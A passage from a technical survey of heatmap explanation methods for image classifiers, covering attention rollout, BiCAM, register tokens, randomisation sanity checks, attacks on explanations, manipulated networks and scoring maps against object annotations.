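An exact split over patch tokens may still say little about the patches. Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, build a medical classifier that gives each final patch token $e_i$ a learned weight $\alpha_i$ and computes

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_i \alpha_i\, w^c\cdot e_i.$$

Each term is one token's exact contribution, but attention has mixed the tokens, so a token's evidence may come from elsewhere in the image. SAP-ViT therefore includes a second network that estimates which input patches supplied the information, and the paper describes the result as approximate. The method picks the tokens to trace by $\alpha_i$, which is the same for every class, so the traced map doesn't vary by class either. Training also rewards the second network for producing a vector that resembles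 the token's own input patch, which may bias the map toward the token's own position.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, measured how much information mixes across patches in ViT-B/16 by applying the trained head to one final patch token at a time. Average accuracy on ImageNet across all positions was 75.75%, compared with 84.2% for the class token. A token from a patch of sky can therefore often identify the animal below. Features in earlier blocks were much more local. For example, one channel was active over gravel but not over the lizard standing on it. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the last block acts as learned pooling.

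*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) came to a different conclusion for models with a class token. The final patch tokens in these models still resembled the image patches at the same positions, and new linear classifiers trained on single tokens did poorly. In a model trained with average pooling, the tokens were much less local, and a classifier using one token did about as well as one using all of them. CAM is exact for average pooling, but a token's position may be least meaningful in that design. This fits the background detections in Swin and MaxViT described earlier, since both models use pooling.

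Applying the head to single patch tokens can even invert a map, so that the background scores higher than the object. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, compared the correct class's average score on object tokens with its average on background tokens, usually in the second-to-last block. In 19 of 25 classifiers, the object scored higher in at least 70% of the photographs. That share was 92.2% for DeiT-B but 1.4% for DeiT-S, a smaller model of the same family, although both models are accurate. Training fits the head to the class token, so patch tokens need not give sensible scores. So if a DeiT-S map shows a dark dog on a bright background, that is not evidence that the model relies on the background.

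### Attention maps have no class

The simplest transformer heatmap shows the weights $a_{ij}$ from the class token to the patches in the last block, averaged over the heads. By that point each token may already contain information from many patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to follow the information back to the input. It averages the attention matrix $A_l$ with the identity matrix $I$, because each block adds its attention output to the old token, and then multiplies the results over all $L$ blocks:

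$$R = \hat A_L \hat A_{L-1}\cdots \hat A_1, \qquad \hat A_l = \tfrac12 A_l + \tfrac12 I.$$

The class token might have a weight of 0.4 on one patch token in the second block, and that token might have a weight of 0.5 on another patch in the first block. After both weights are halved, this route adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the other patch's value.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. Their network predicted whether the next verb in a sentence was singular or plural, and they blanked out one word at a time to see how much each mattered. The rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the weights with gradients, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. They warn that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. For example, it ignores the value vectors and always weights the old token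 and the attention output equally.

Neither map depends on the class. The network computes all its attention weights before the classification head computes any logit, and neither formula uses the class weights $w^c$. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, each map is the same for "dog", "cat" and "teapot". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes the same point about rollout, which estimates what reaches the class token regardless of which logit is highest.

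Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show evidence against a class. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) checked whether the sign of the largest weight in an explanation matched the direction of that input's effect on the prediction. Methods whose weights all have the same sign, such as raw attention, did worst, and combining attention with gradients largely fixed the problem.

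### Bringing in the logit

Suppose a network has one attention head, and the class token's attention output goes straight to a linear classifier with no bias. The input photograph has three patches.

| | Dog patch | Cat patch | Grass patch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value vector times dog weights | 5 | −2 | 0 | |
| Contribution to dog logit | 1.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.1 |
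| Value vector times cat weights | −1 | 6 | 0 | |
| Contribution to cat logit | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 |

The attention map is brightest over the grass, which contributes nothing to either logit. Multiplying each value vector by the class weights gives a separate signed map for each class, and in this example the contributions are exact. In a deeper network, the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention output replaces the class weights, and the contributions are approximate.

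Other methods use gradients differently. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) passes relevance back through the attention layers and the additions between them to get class-specific maps. Grad-CAM can treat the 768 numbers in each token as channels, drop the class token and arrange the 196 patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid. But "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" can refer to several methods. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), Wall, Wang and colleagues list six places in a block that could supply the features, including the attention weights. They examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, and most did not fully explain how they had adapted it.

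### BiCAM

BiCAM, by Su and Luo, applies the calculation in the table to several blocks and keeps the signs. For each head $h$ in block $l$, it takes the class token's raw attention scores, divides them by a temperature $T$ and applies softmax to get a weight $\alpha^{l}_{h,j}$ for patch $j$. A backward pass from the logit gives the gradient $g^{l}_h$ at the class token's attention output. BiCAM multiplies each patch's value vector by this gradient and by the attention weight, then adds up the heads and blocks:

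$$M^c_j = \sum_l\sum_h \alpha^{l}_{h,j}\,\big(v^{l}_{h,j}\cdot g^{l}_h\big).$$

The method uses the last two thirds of the blocks (eight of the 12 in ViT-B/16) and does not clip negative values. It then arranges the patch values in a grid and enlarges the grid. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive over the elephant and negative over the zebra, and the map for "zebra" is the reverse.

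The temperature changes the attention weights, so BiCAM doesn't follow the network's own computation exactly. At the default of $T=2$, two patches whose attention weights have a ratio of 9 to 1 in the network get a ratio of 3 to 1 in the map. Su and Luo chose this value, and the number of blocks, by testing on PASCAL VOC. The IoU with the annotated objects was 37.0% at $T=2$, compared with 10.5% at $T=1$ and 20.6% at $T=3$. Using all 12 blocks lowered it to 28.4%. But $T=3$ did better on their patch-removal test (0.490 against 0.463), as did using all 12 blocks (0.475 against 0.463), so the default settings suit plausibility better than faithfulness.

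On VOC and COCO, they compared the positive regions with objects of the chosen class and the negative regions with the other annotated objects. The table gives the IoU in percent. AG-CAM also combines attention with gradients, but its maps are not signed.

| | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| Relevance propagation | 16.8 | 11.6 |
| AG-CAM | 35.6 | 28.1 |
| BiCAM, positive regions | 37.0 | 29.7 |
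| BiCAM, negative regions | 25.9 | 11.4 |

The negative regions match other objects fairly well on VOC and poorly on COCO. A poor match doesn't make the regions wrong, since evidence against a class can also lie in the background or on the object itself. On ImageNet, where Su and Luo scored the signed map as a whole, BiCAM covered 93% of the object area, but only 59% of the area it marked was object, compared with 83% for AG-CAM. One would expect this if min-max scaling had moved the zero of the signed map, as described earlier.

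The removal test blanked the 196 patches one at a time, once from the least important to the most and once in reverse. The score is the area under the first accuracy curve minus the area under the second. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.382, AG-CAM 0.369 and rollout 0.269. On VOC photographs with two classes, BiCAM scored 0.463 and AG-CAM 0.427. The ImageNet gain came entirely from removing the least important patches first. A signed map may have an advantage in that order because it puts harmful patches before neutral ones, while a clipped map scores both as zero.

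BiCAM's negative values describe only the effect of tiny changes, so negative values on the zebra don't imply that painting it out would raise the "tusker" score. Su and Luo acknowledge that gradients can be noisy, that nobody knows the correct map for these photographs, and that they did not test the maps on users. BiCAM starts from a single logit, so a shift shared by all classes can also change the signs of its values.

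They also summarise each map in one number, the positive-to-negative ratio:

$$\mathrm{PNR} = \frac{\sum_j \max(M_j,0)}{\sum_j \max(-M_j,0)+\varepsilon}.$$

The ratio depends on the unit of counting. For the dog logit in the four-cell network, it is 1.33 when counted by cell, 1.2 by channel and cell, and 1.5 after merging the cells into two regions. Su and Luo use the ratio to detect adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool a classifier. Three kinds of attack raised the ratio by 0.46 to 0.79 on average. However, they compute their detection score by subtracting the clean original's ratio from the attacked image's ratio, and a real detector would not have the clean original. They did not compare the method with dedicated detectors or test it against attackers who know about it.

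### Bright spots in empty background

Attention maps of large transformers often show a few intense spots over plain sky or wall. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these spots to patch tokens with an unusually large norm, or vector length. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, about 2% of tokens had roughly ten times the usual norm. These tokens tended to lie on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

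These high-norm tokens had lost much of their local information. A linear model could recover a token's position 42% of the time for normal tokens and 23% for high-norm ones. But the high-norm tokens held more information about the whole image. Using one randomly chosen token, a classifier identified the aircraft model in 79% of photographs when the token had a high norm and in 17% when it was normal. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network reuses uninformative patches as storage. A bright spot on a patch of sky can therefore accurately reflect the flow of information between tokens without showing that the sky itself mattered.

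Their remedy is to add a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the network discards at the end. In the three models they retrained with registers, the high-norm tokens disappeared from the output and accuracy hardly changed. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) imitates the effect of registers without retraining by editing the neurons that create the high norms.

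Registers don't guarantee a clean heatmap, though. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed that registers clean up the attention maps of the largest DINOv2, but found high-norm tokens in some small models too. In DINOv2-L, they found attention spots on tokens with ordinary norms, so checking the norms is not enough to detect every spot. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) turned attention maps into object masks. Registers raised the masks' IoU from 47% to 61% for the largest DINOv2 but lowered it from 55% to 52% for DINOv2-L.

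Ma and colleagues also looked for the cause. In DINOv2-L, the affected patches first put unusually high attention on the class token, around block 15. Their norms rose about two blocks later, and the class token put high attention on them only after that. Blocking all attention from patches to the class token cut the average norm of these patches by 76% and reduced their share of the class token's attention from 29% to 12%. The patches' attention to the class token is therefore a major cause, though some of the effect remained. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, put more weight on training, arguing that labels for whole images let the network use background patches as a shortcut for representing the overall content.

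### When the class is a sentence

CLIP and similar models have one network for images and another for text, trained so that matching images and texts have similar vectors. To classify a photograph, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the sentence whose vector is most similar to the image's. The text vector takes the place of the class weights, so a heatmap can be made for any sentence. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) makes Grad-CAM maps for CLIP by taking the gradient of the similarity score instead of a logit.

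Comparing the text vector directly with each patch token is simpler, but it usually highlights the wrong regions. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) calls this effect "opposite visualization", because the background is bright and the object dark. Schaffer and colleagues found it in all 26 image-text models they tested. The object scored higher than the background in at most 22.5% of photographs for any model, and in 2.0% for CLIP-B/16. Other researchers have treated this as a flaw and changed CLIP's attention to correct it. Such a change can help to find objects, but the new map describes the altered calculation, not the original one. Schaffer and colleagues see no reason why the patch tokens should match the text, since training compares the text only with the vector for the whole image.

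Several methods measure influence on the similarity score instead. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights token features by channel and by position, because CLIP's attention maps are usually too sparse to be useful. *PCLM* (2026) describes CCI, which masks groups of patch features in the attention layers and records how far the similarity falls. gScoreCAM uses gradients to choose the most important channels and applies Score-CAM's masking only to those. According to Eshghi and colleagues, this makes it about eight times faster on CLIP.

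A map for one sentence can highlight areas that would match many sentences. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) splits the similarity score into direct contributions from the image tokens, then subtracts a second sentence's map from the first's. The result shows which areas make the image more similar to the first sentence than to the second. As with logits, anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, and the map depends on the sentence chosen for comparison.

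## Maps that survive a scrambled network or can be altered at will

Replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers ruins it as a classifier, so a heatmap that looks the same afterwards can't have shown what the network had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this test to an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet. They randomised the network one block at a time, starting from the final layer, until no learned weights remained after 17 steps. At each step they compared the new map with the original. They also randomised individual layers while leaving the rest intact.

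Grad-CAM and plain pixel gradients passed because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because they produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation computes pixel gradients but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by the result to add fine detail.

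In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Grad-CAM's maps broke up into more separate patches, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

An untrained network can produce a recognisable outline because of how convolution works. In a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. The same positions are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but it changes at an edge, where different positions are active. The map therefore traces edges whatever the filter's weights are, and a person may mistake the outline of a bird for evidence that the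 network recognised the bird.

Multiplying a gradient by the input has a similar effect. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues found that the input's structure appears in the resulting map regardless of the network's weights (*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, 2021). In the Inception experiment, the bird stayed visible in such maps after several blocks were randomized. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values, but for signed values it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The same method can therefore pass or fail the test depending on whether the tester keeps the signs.

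### Problems with the score

Another common measure of similarity is SSIM, which compares two maps patch by patch. For two patches at the same position, it is

$$\frac{c+2m_1m_2}{c+m_1^2+m_2^2}\times\frac{d+2v_{12}}{d+v_1+v_2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the patches' means, $v_1$ and $v_2$ their variances, $v_{12}$ their covariance, and $c$ and $d$ are constants. A low value after randomisation counts in a method's favour. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that this rewards noise. If a method drew a new random pattern every time, the covariance would be about zero and the score would be close to the best possible, although the maps would contain no information. Pixel gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do so well.

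SSIM may understate how much Grad-CAM's maps change when the network is scrambled. In the Inception experiment, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed as high as that of the two guided methods, even though the researchers judged that Grad-CAM passed overall. An enlarged coarse map has large areas that are almost flat. In those areas, the variances of both maps are close to zero, so SSIM's second factor is close to 1 whether or not the maps agree.

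Randomising from the top also changes the network less than one might expect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. Much of the original calculation survived because ResNets have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. The maps also stayed much the same, as faithful maps should in this case.

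Strong features also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose every value in one group of features is at least $K$ times as large as any value in another group, and the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. The probability that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution is at most

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\Big(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\Big),$$

where $n_L$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of strong and weak features. For groups of equal size and $K=5$, this is about 6%. A map made from an untouched feature grid will therefore often stay bright in the same places after the layers above it have become random.

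Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with one that leaves the network unchanged. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each map with blurred copies and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than plain gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. Blurring creates unusual images, so this test is imperfect too. They advise using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank the methods that pass.

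The result can also depend on the images used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it for good reason. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks should differ. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the relevant photograph, while those of a random network highlighted both.

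Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what a network has learned, though the evidence is mainly example maps. On ordinary photographs with one central object, a user still can't tell from a guided map whether the network has learned anything.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) keeps the basic idea but proposes two fixes. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other replaces the similarity score with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes after the whole network is randomized.

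### Class activation maps with a random head

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the test in 2026 on an EfficientNet that classifies brain tumours. They used 60 MRI slices and five random draws, and measured the absolute rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation. The table shows these correlations after randomising only the classifier head, then everything down to a middle block, then everything down to an early block. The last column gives the share of 859 slices in which the original map's brightest point lay inside the tumour.

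| Method | Head only | Down to middle block | Down to early block | Brightest point in tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 | 12.2% |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 | 30.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 | 23.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 | 7.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 | 19.9% |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 | 25.4% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, merged layers | 0.280 | 0.264 | 0.362 | 43.3% |

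Eigen-CAM's correlation is 1 because it never uses the head. LayerCAM uses gradients from the head but keeps only the positive ones. With random weights, roughly half of the gradients are positive, and adding up any random half of the feature maps gives much the same picture of where the grid is active in general. This probably explains LayerCAM's correlation of 0.920, and it fits the result for Grad-CAM++, which also discards negative gradients and has the next-highest correlation.

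Among the existing methods, LayerCAM most often placed its brightest point inside the tumour. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues consider this weak evidence that it explains the classifier, because almost the same map appears when the classifier can no longer tell the tumour types apart. A tumour may simply produce strong features whichever type it is. (On PASCAL VOC photographs LayerCAM had no such lead, with 84.8% compared with 91.4% for HiResCAM.)

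They go further and conclude that the LayerCAM and Eigen-CAM maps depend largely on the structure of the image rather than on what the model learned. The first column doesn't support that, because only the head is random at that stage and every layer below it still has its trained weights. Once those layers are random too, both correlations fall well below 1. The maps depend on learned features, but they contain little information about how the head uses those features to choose a class.

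Small differences further down the table mean little. The researchers took the absolute value of each correlation, so even unrelated maps have an average correlation above zero. That average would be about 0.10 for two sets of 64 independent values. But neighbouring cells resemble each other, and if a map has only about ten independent regions, the average rises to 0.27. In the two deeper stages, the spread between random draws was also larger than most of the differences between methods.

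Mucsányi and colleagues call the test a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet, but researchers sometimes treat it as sufficient. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats low correlations after randomisation as a sign that the regions highlighted by its own model "are indeed what the model sees". But a method that draws random blobs would pass too. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM have similar scores in the first column, yet in the blind-strip experiment Grad-CAM highlighted pixels that could not affect the output. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way.

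### Small changes to the image

A map can also be too sensitive. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows that two nearly identical images with the same predicted class can have very different maps. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes the attack, which worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients and the related method DeepLIFT. The attack moves an image along the boundary between two classes, rather than across it as an ordinary adversarial attack does, so the predicted class stays the same while the gradients change. The original paper does not conclude that this makes maps meaningless, just as adversarial attacks on predictions don't make neural networks useless.

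Gu and colleagues adapted the attack to CAM, using a small network that recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign. The attack repeatedly adjusts the pixels to lower the sum of the map's 15 brightest cells, without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. On a "no entry" sign, a limit of 0.002 left 14 of the 15 cells among the brightest, and a limit of 0.07 left three. If pixel values span a range of 1, 0.07 is about 18 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The procedure as they describe it has no step to keep the predicted class the same.

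CAM is still exact for both versions of the sign because this network has average pooling and a linear head. The features in the last grid did change. A logit is the average of its map, so it can stay the same while the evidence moves to different cells. In the four-cell example, dog maps of 4, −1, −2, 0 and 0, −1, −2, 4 both average 0.25. An unstable CAM map is therefore a sign of unstable features, and smoothing the map does not make the network stable.

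Gu and colleagues also developed a defence called CORGI, which certifies that no change up to a certain size can replace any of the brightest cells. From the possible feature values, it computes a lower bound $L_i$ and an upper bound $U_i$ for every cell $i$ of the map. If $T$ is the set of the $k$ brightest cells, the set cannot change as long as

$$\min_{i\in T}L_i \ge \max_{i\notin T}U_i.$$

For example, if no cell in the set can fall below 2.1 and no other cell can rise above 2.0, the same cells remain the brightest. CORGI searches for the largest pixel change for which this holds. A looser version guarantees only that the $k$ brightest cells stay among the brightest $k_2$, where $k_2$ is larger than $k$.

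For the "no entry" sign, the certified limit was 0.0009. One step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.0039 on the same scale, so no other 8-bit image falls within the guarantee. On average, the smallest successful attacks were four to five times as large as the certified limits, and the true limit lies between the two. These results come from a network with only four convolutional layers.

Even with the certificate, the order of the cells within the set can change. The predicted class can also change, unless the user computes a separate certificate for the class and takes the smaller of the two limits. The certificate also does not show that the original map was faithful, since a map that always displayed the same picture would be perfectly stable.

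### Networks built to mislead

In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) edited VGG-16 by hand, without retraining it, so that its Grad-CAM maps showed a picture they had chosen. They added a 513th channel to the last convolutional layer and put the picture there, with values far larger than those in the other 512 channels. They connected this channel to the next layer with large weights, which gave it a large gradient, and adjusted the biases to cancel its effect on the output.

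One edited network always produced a flat map and another always produced a smiley face. Accuracy on ImageNet was 71.592% before the edits and 71.594% after either one, a difference the researchers attribute to rounding. Anyone who looked at a few maps would notice the smiley face, so the researchers made two versions that are harder to detect. In one, a small random network generates a different misleading map for each photograph. In the other, the maps are normal unless a smiley sticker appears in the picture, and then they highlight only the sticker. With three stickers added to every test image, the original and edited networks both had an accuracy of 69.048%.

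The two later versions add the same small term to every logit:

$$G = \varepsilon\,\Big(c\sum_{i,j} A^{513}_{ij} \bmod 1\Big), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01,\quad c = 10{,}000.$$

As the sum grows, $G$ repeatedly climbs from 0 to 0.01 and drops back to 0. Its slope is $\varepsilon c = 100$, but it never changes a logit by more than 0.01. Grad-CAM uses only the slope, so it gives the extra channel an enormous weight.

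Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, achieved a similar result by ordinary training. They fine-tuned VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet with the loss

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{map}},$$

where the first term penalises wrong classifications, the second penalises maps that differ from what the trainer wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. To move the highlight to the edge of the picture, for instance, the second term was the average squared difference between the network's map and a picture of a bright frame. Other versions lowered the values of the pixels that had originally been brightest, or moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position.

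They also swapped the maps of two classes. They made images that combined photographs of African elephants and fire engines, then trained the network so that its "elephant" map matched the original network's "fire engine" map, and the reverse. Across all these manipulations, top-1 accuracy fell by about 2% and top-5 accuracy by about 1%. The effects carried over to validation images not used in fine-tuning. They also carried over between methods, so a network trained to distort the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation could also distort those from Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation test, but this does not protect it here, because a map that depends on the weights can be changed by training them.

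### A false map or a changed computation

Viering and colleagues do not consider Grad-CAM broken, because it has proved useful for normally trained networks. But they argue that their edited networks are valid classifiers and should have valid explanations too. Whether the misleading maps are false depends on which manipulation produced them.

The maps from the steep, tiny term are false because the extra channel dominates them, even though removing it would change each logit by at most 0.01. The term is also the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. A Grad-CAM map for the difference between two logits would give the extra channel a weight of zero and restore the original evidence.

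With the flat map, the answer depends on the intervention. Setting the extra channel to zero would lower the input to every unit in the next layer by 490,000, and ReLU would then set all their outputs to zero. The classifier therefore needs that channel, but the channel has the same values for every photograph, so it can't explain why the network called one picture a dog and another a boat.

The fine-tuned networks are harder to judge. ResNet-50 ends in average pooling and a linear head, so a Grad-CAM map from the grid that feeds the pooling is exact up to the final ReLU, both before and after the manipulation. If the map is now bright along the frame, the cells there supply the positive part of the logit. But the classifier is almost as accurate as before, and the objects are usually nearer the middle. Fine-tuning has probably made the network carry evidence from the object to the border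 cells, which can draw on most of the image. The map would then correctly show which cells contribute to the logit but mislead readers about where in the photograph the evidence lies.

Heo and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier that predicts people's incomes. Before fine-tuning, a map made with layer-wise relevance propagation gave high importance to race and sex. Afterward, the map no longer did, and the accuracy was essentially the same. They present this as a way for a developer to hide a bias from a regulator, but the new map alone doesn't show whether the classifier still uses race and sex or has learned to rely on other information. A regulator who can run the model could change the entry for race, keep everything else the same, and see whether the predicted income changes.

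## Testing against object annotations

For most photographs, nobody knows which regions the network used, so researchers often compare the heatmap with an object annotation, a box or outline that a person has drawn around the labelled object. This comparison measures plausibility directly. Whether the tester can also infer anything about faithfulness depends on what else they know.

### Four ways to score a map

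Take the dog map of the four-cell network, 4, −1, −2, 0, and suppose that the dog fills cells 1 and 2.

The pointing game checks whether the map's highest value lies inside the annotation. Here it does, so the map counts as a hit. The hit rate is the share of images with a hit.

The energy-based pointing game, also known as relevance mass, is the share of the map's positive total that lies inside the annotation $O$:

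$$E = \frac{\sum_{i\in O}\max(M_i,0)}{\sum_i \max(M_i,0)}.$$

Only cell 1 is positive, so the share is 100%.

Intersection over union (IoU) needs a threshold $t$ first. If $B_t$ is the set of cells with at least a fraction $t$ of the map's maximum, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B_t\cap O|}{|B_t\cup O|}.$$

At half the maximum, only cell 1 qualifies. It covers one of the dog's two cells, which gives 50%.

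Pixel average precision needs no threshold. It ranks all pixels from highest to lowest value and computes the precision at each pixel that belongs to the object. Precision is the share of pixels up to that point in the ranking that belong to the object, and the score is the average of these precisions. The dog map ranks the cells 1, 4, 2, 3. The precision is 1 at cell 1 and 2/3 at cell 2, so the score is 0.83.

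The table adds the clipped dog map and two invented maps.

| Map | Cell values | Pointing game | Energy inside | IoU at half maximum | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog map, signed | 4, −1, −2, 0 | Hit | 100% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Dog map, clipped | 4, 0, 0, 0 | Hit | 100% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Invented, broad | 2, 3, 1, 1 | Hit | 71% | 100% | 1 |
| Invented, peak outside the dog | 3, 3, 4, 0 | Miss | 60% | 67% | 0.67 |

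The first three measures ignore negative values, so the signed and clipped maps get the same scores. Average precision can use negative values. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) ranks pixels by their signed values, which puts evidence against the class at the bottom. Average precision depends only on this order, not on which values are above or below zero. Min-max scaling keeps the order, so it leaves average precision unchanged, but it lowers the signed map's energy score from 100% to 78% because cells 2 and 4 become positive.

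IoU depends heavily on the threshold. With the threshold at 20% of the maximum, the broad map marks all four cells and its IoU drops from 100% to 50%. Kuturin and colleagues always marked the brightest 20% of pixels, while Draelos and Carin tried 49 thresholds each time and kept the best. IoU figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

Choosing the best threshold also requires annotations, even though these methods are meant to find objects without them. Choe, Oh and colleagues raised this problem in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020). They proposed tuning every method on the same small set of annotated images, kept separate from the test images. Under those conditions, the newer methods of the time did not improve much on CAM.

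### When the evidence lies outside the outline

If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and has a low IoU with the boat. Draelos and Carin therefore conclude that researchers should never use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct. The map would have to be compared with the locations the model used, but people cannot draw those by hand. If they understood the network well enough to do so, they would not need a heatmap. Draelos and Carin extend the objection to studies that ask people how well a map fits the object, because the raters are in effect estimating IoU by eye.

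In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a thought experiment. Radiographers put a small "L" or "R" on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. Suppose that in some dataset every image with a fracture has an "R", every image without one has an "L", and the network looks only at the letter. One explanation method always highlights the letter, and another highlights bones at random. The second sometimes lands on a fracture and so gets the better score, although only the first shows what the network used. Earlier researchers found that a real pneumonia classifier sometimes relied on these markers.

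A correct map can also score badly when the network uses only the object. In the table above, the signed dog map is exact, yet it has the lowest IoU because only one of the dog's two cells raised the score. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of an enlarged heart, which radiologists tend to outline in full, although a classifier may need only the edges that show its width.

A low score therefore doesn't show whether the map is wrong or the network used something other than the whole object. Draelos and Carin, who raise this objection themselves, reply that knowing the map is faithful rules out the first possibility. With CAM or HiResCAM on a suitable network, overlap then tests the model. High overlap suggests that the model relies on the objects, and low overlap suggests that it relies partly on their surroundings. The second inference is weaker because a coarse grid or reliance on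 part of an object also lowers the overlap. If the tester has instead planted the evidence and knows what the network used, overlap with that region tests the map.

Draelos and Carin add that only a proof can show whether a method is faithful to a type of model. That seems too strict, because cutting the source tag out of the horse photographs gave good evidence about one classifier's heatmaps without a proof.

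When the goal is simply to find the object, overlap is the right measure, whatever the network used.

### Maps made without the network

A heatmap's score should be compared with the score of a map that contains no information about the network. A point placed at random hits the object with a probability equal to the object's share of the image. In the PASCAL VOC photographs that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used, the boxes cover 44% of the image on average, so random points would hit the object in about 44% of the photographs. Grad-CAM's hit rate in the pointing game was 89%, about twice chance. On the brain scans, where tumours cover about 3% of the image, its hit rate was 20%, roughly seven times chance.

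For IoU, the simplest control is a map that is equally bright everywhere. It marks the whole image at any threshold, so its IoU equals the object's share of the image, again about 44% on the PASCAL photographs. All ten maps that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared on those photographs scored lower. The best, Grad-CAM++, reached 42.8%, but its lift was lower than HiResCAM's (1.40 against 1.63), which suggests that it scored well on these large objects by spreading widely.

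Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle. Kuturin and colleagues controlled for this when they tested heatmaps for a detector of AI-generated images. They had trained the detector, whose main component is a vision transformer, on photographs from marketplace reviews, where a faked picture can earn a refund. For the test, they used photographs that AI tools had edited locally, with masks of the regions the tools had been asked to change. The three controls were a centred blob that is the same for every picture, random noise, and a map of the edges in the photograph. The table shows results for 200 edited photographs.

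| Map | Hit rate, pointing game | Energy inside mask | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.5% | 16.8% | 0.170 |
| Centred blob | 56.0% | 21.6% | 0.462 |
| Edges of the photograph | 65.0% | 25.2% | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 60.5% | 28.7% | 0.256 |
| Region ensemble | 44.0% | 22.6% | 0.466 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 20.5% | 16.1% | 0.183 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.8% | 8.4% | 0.112 |

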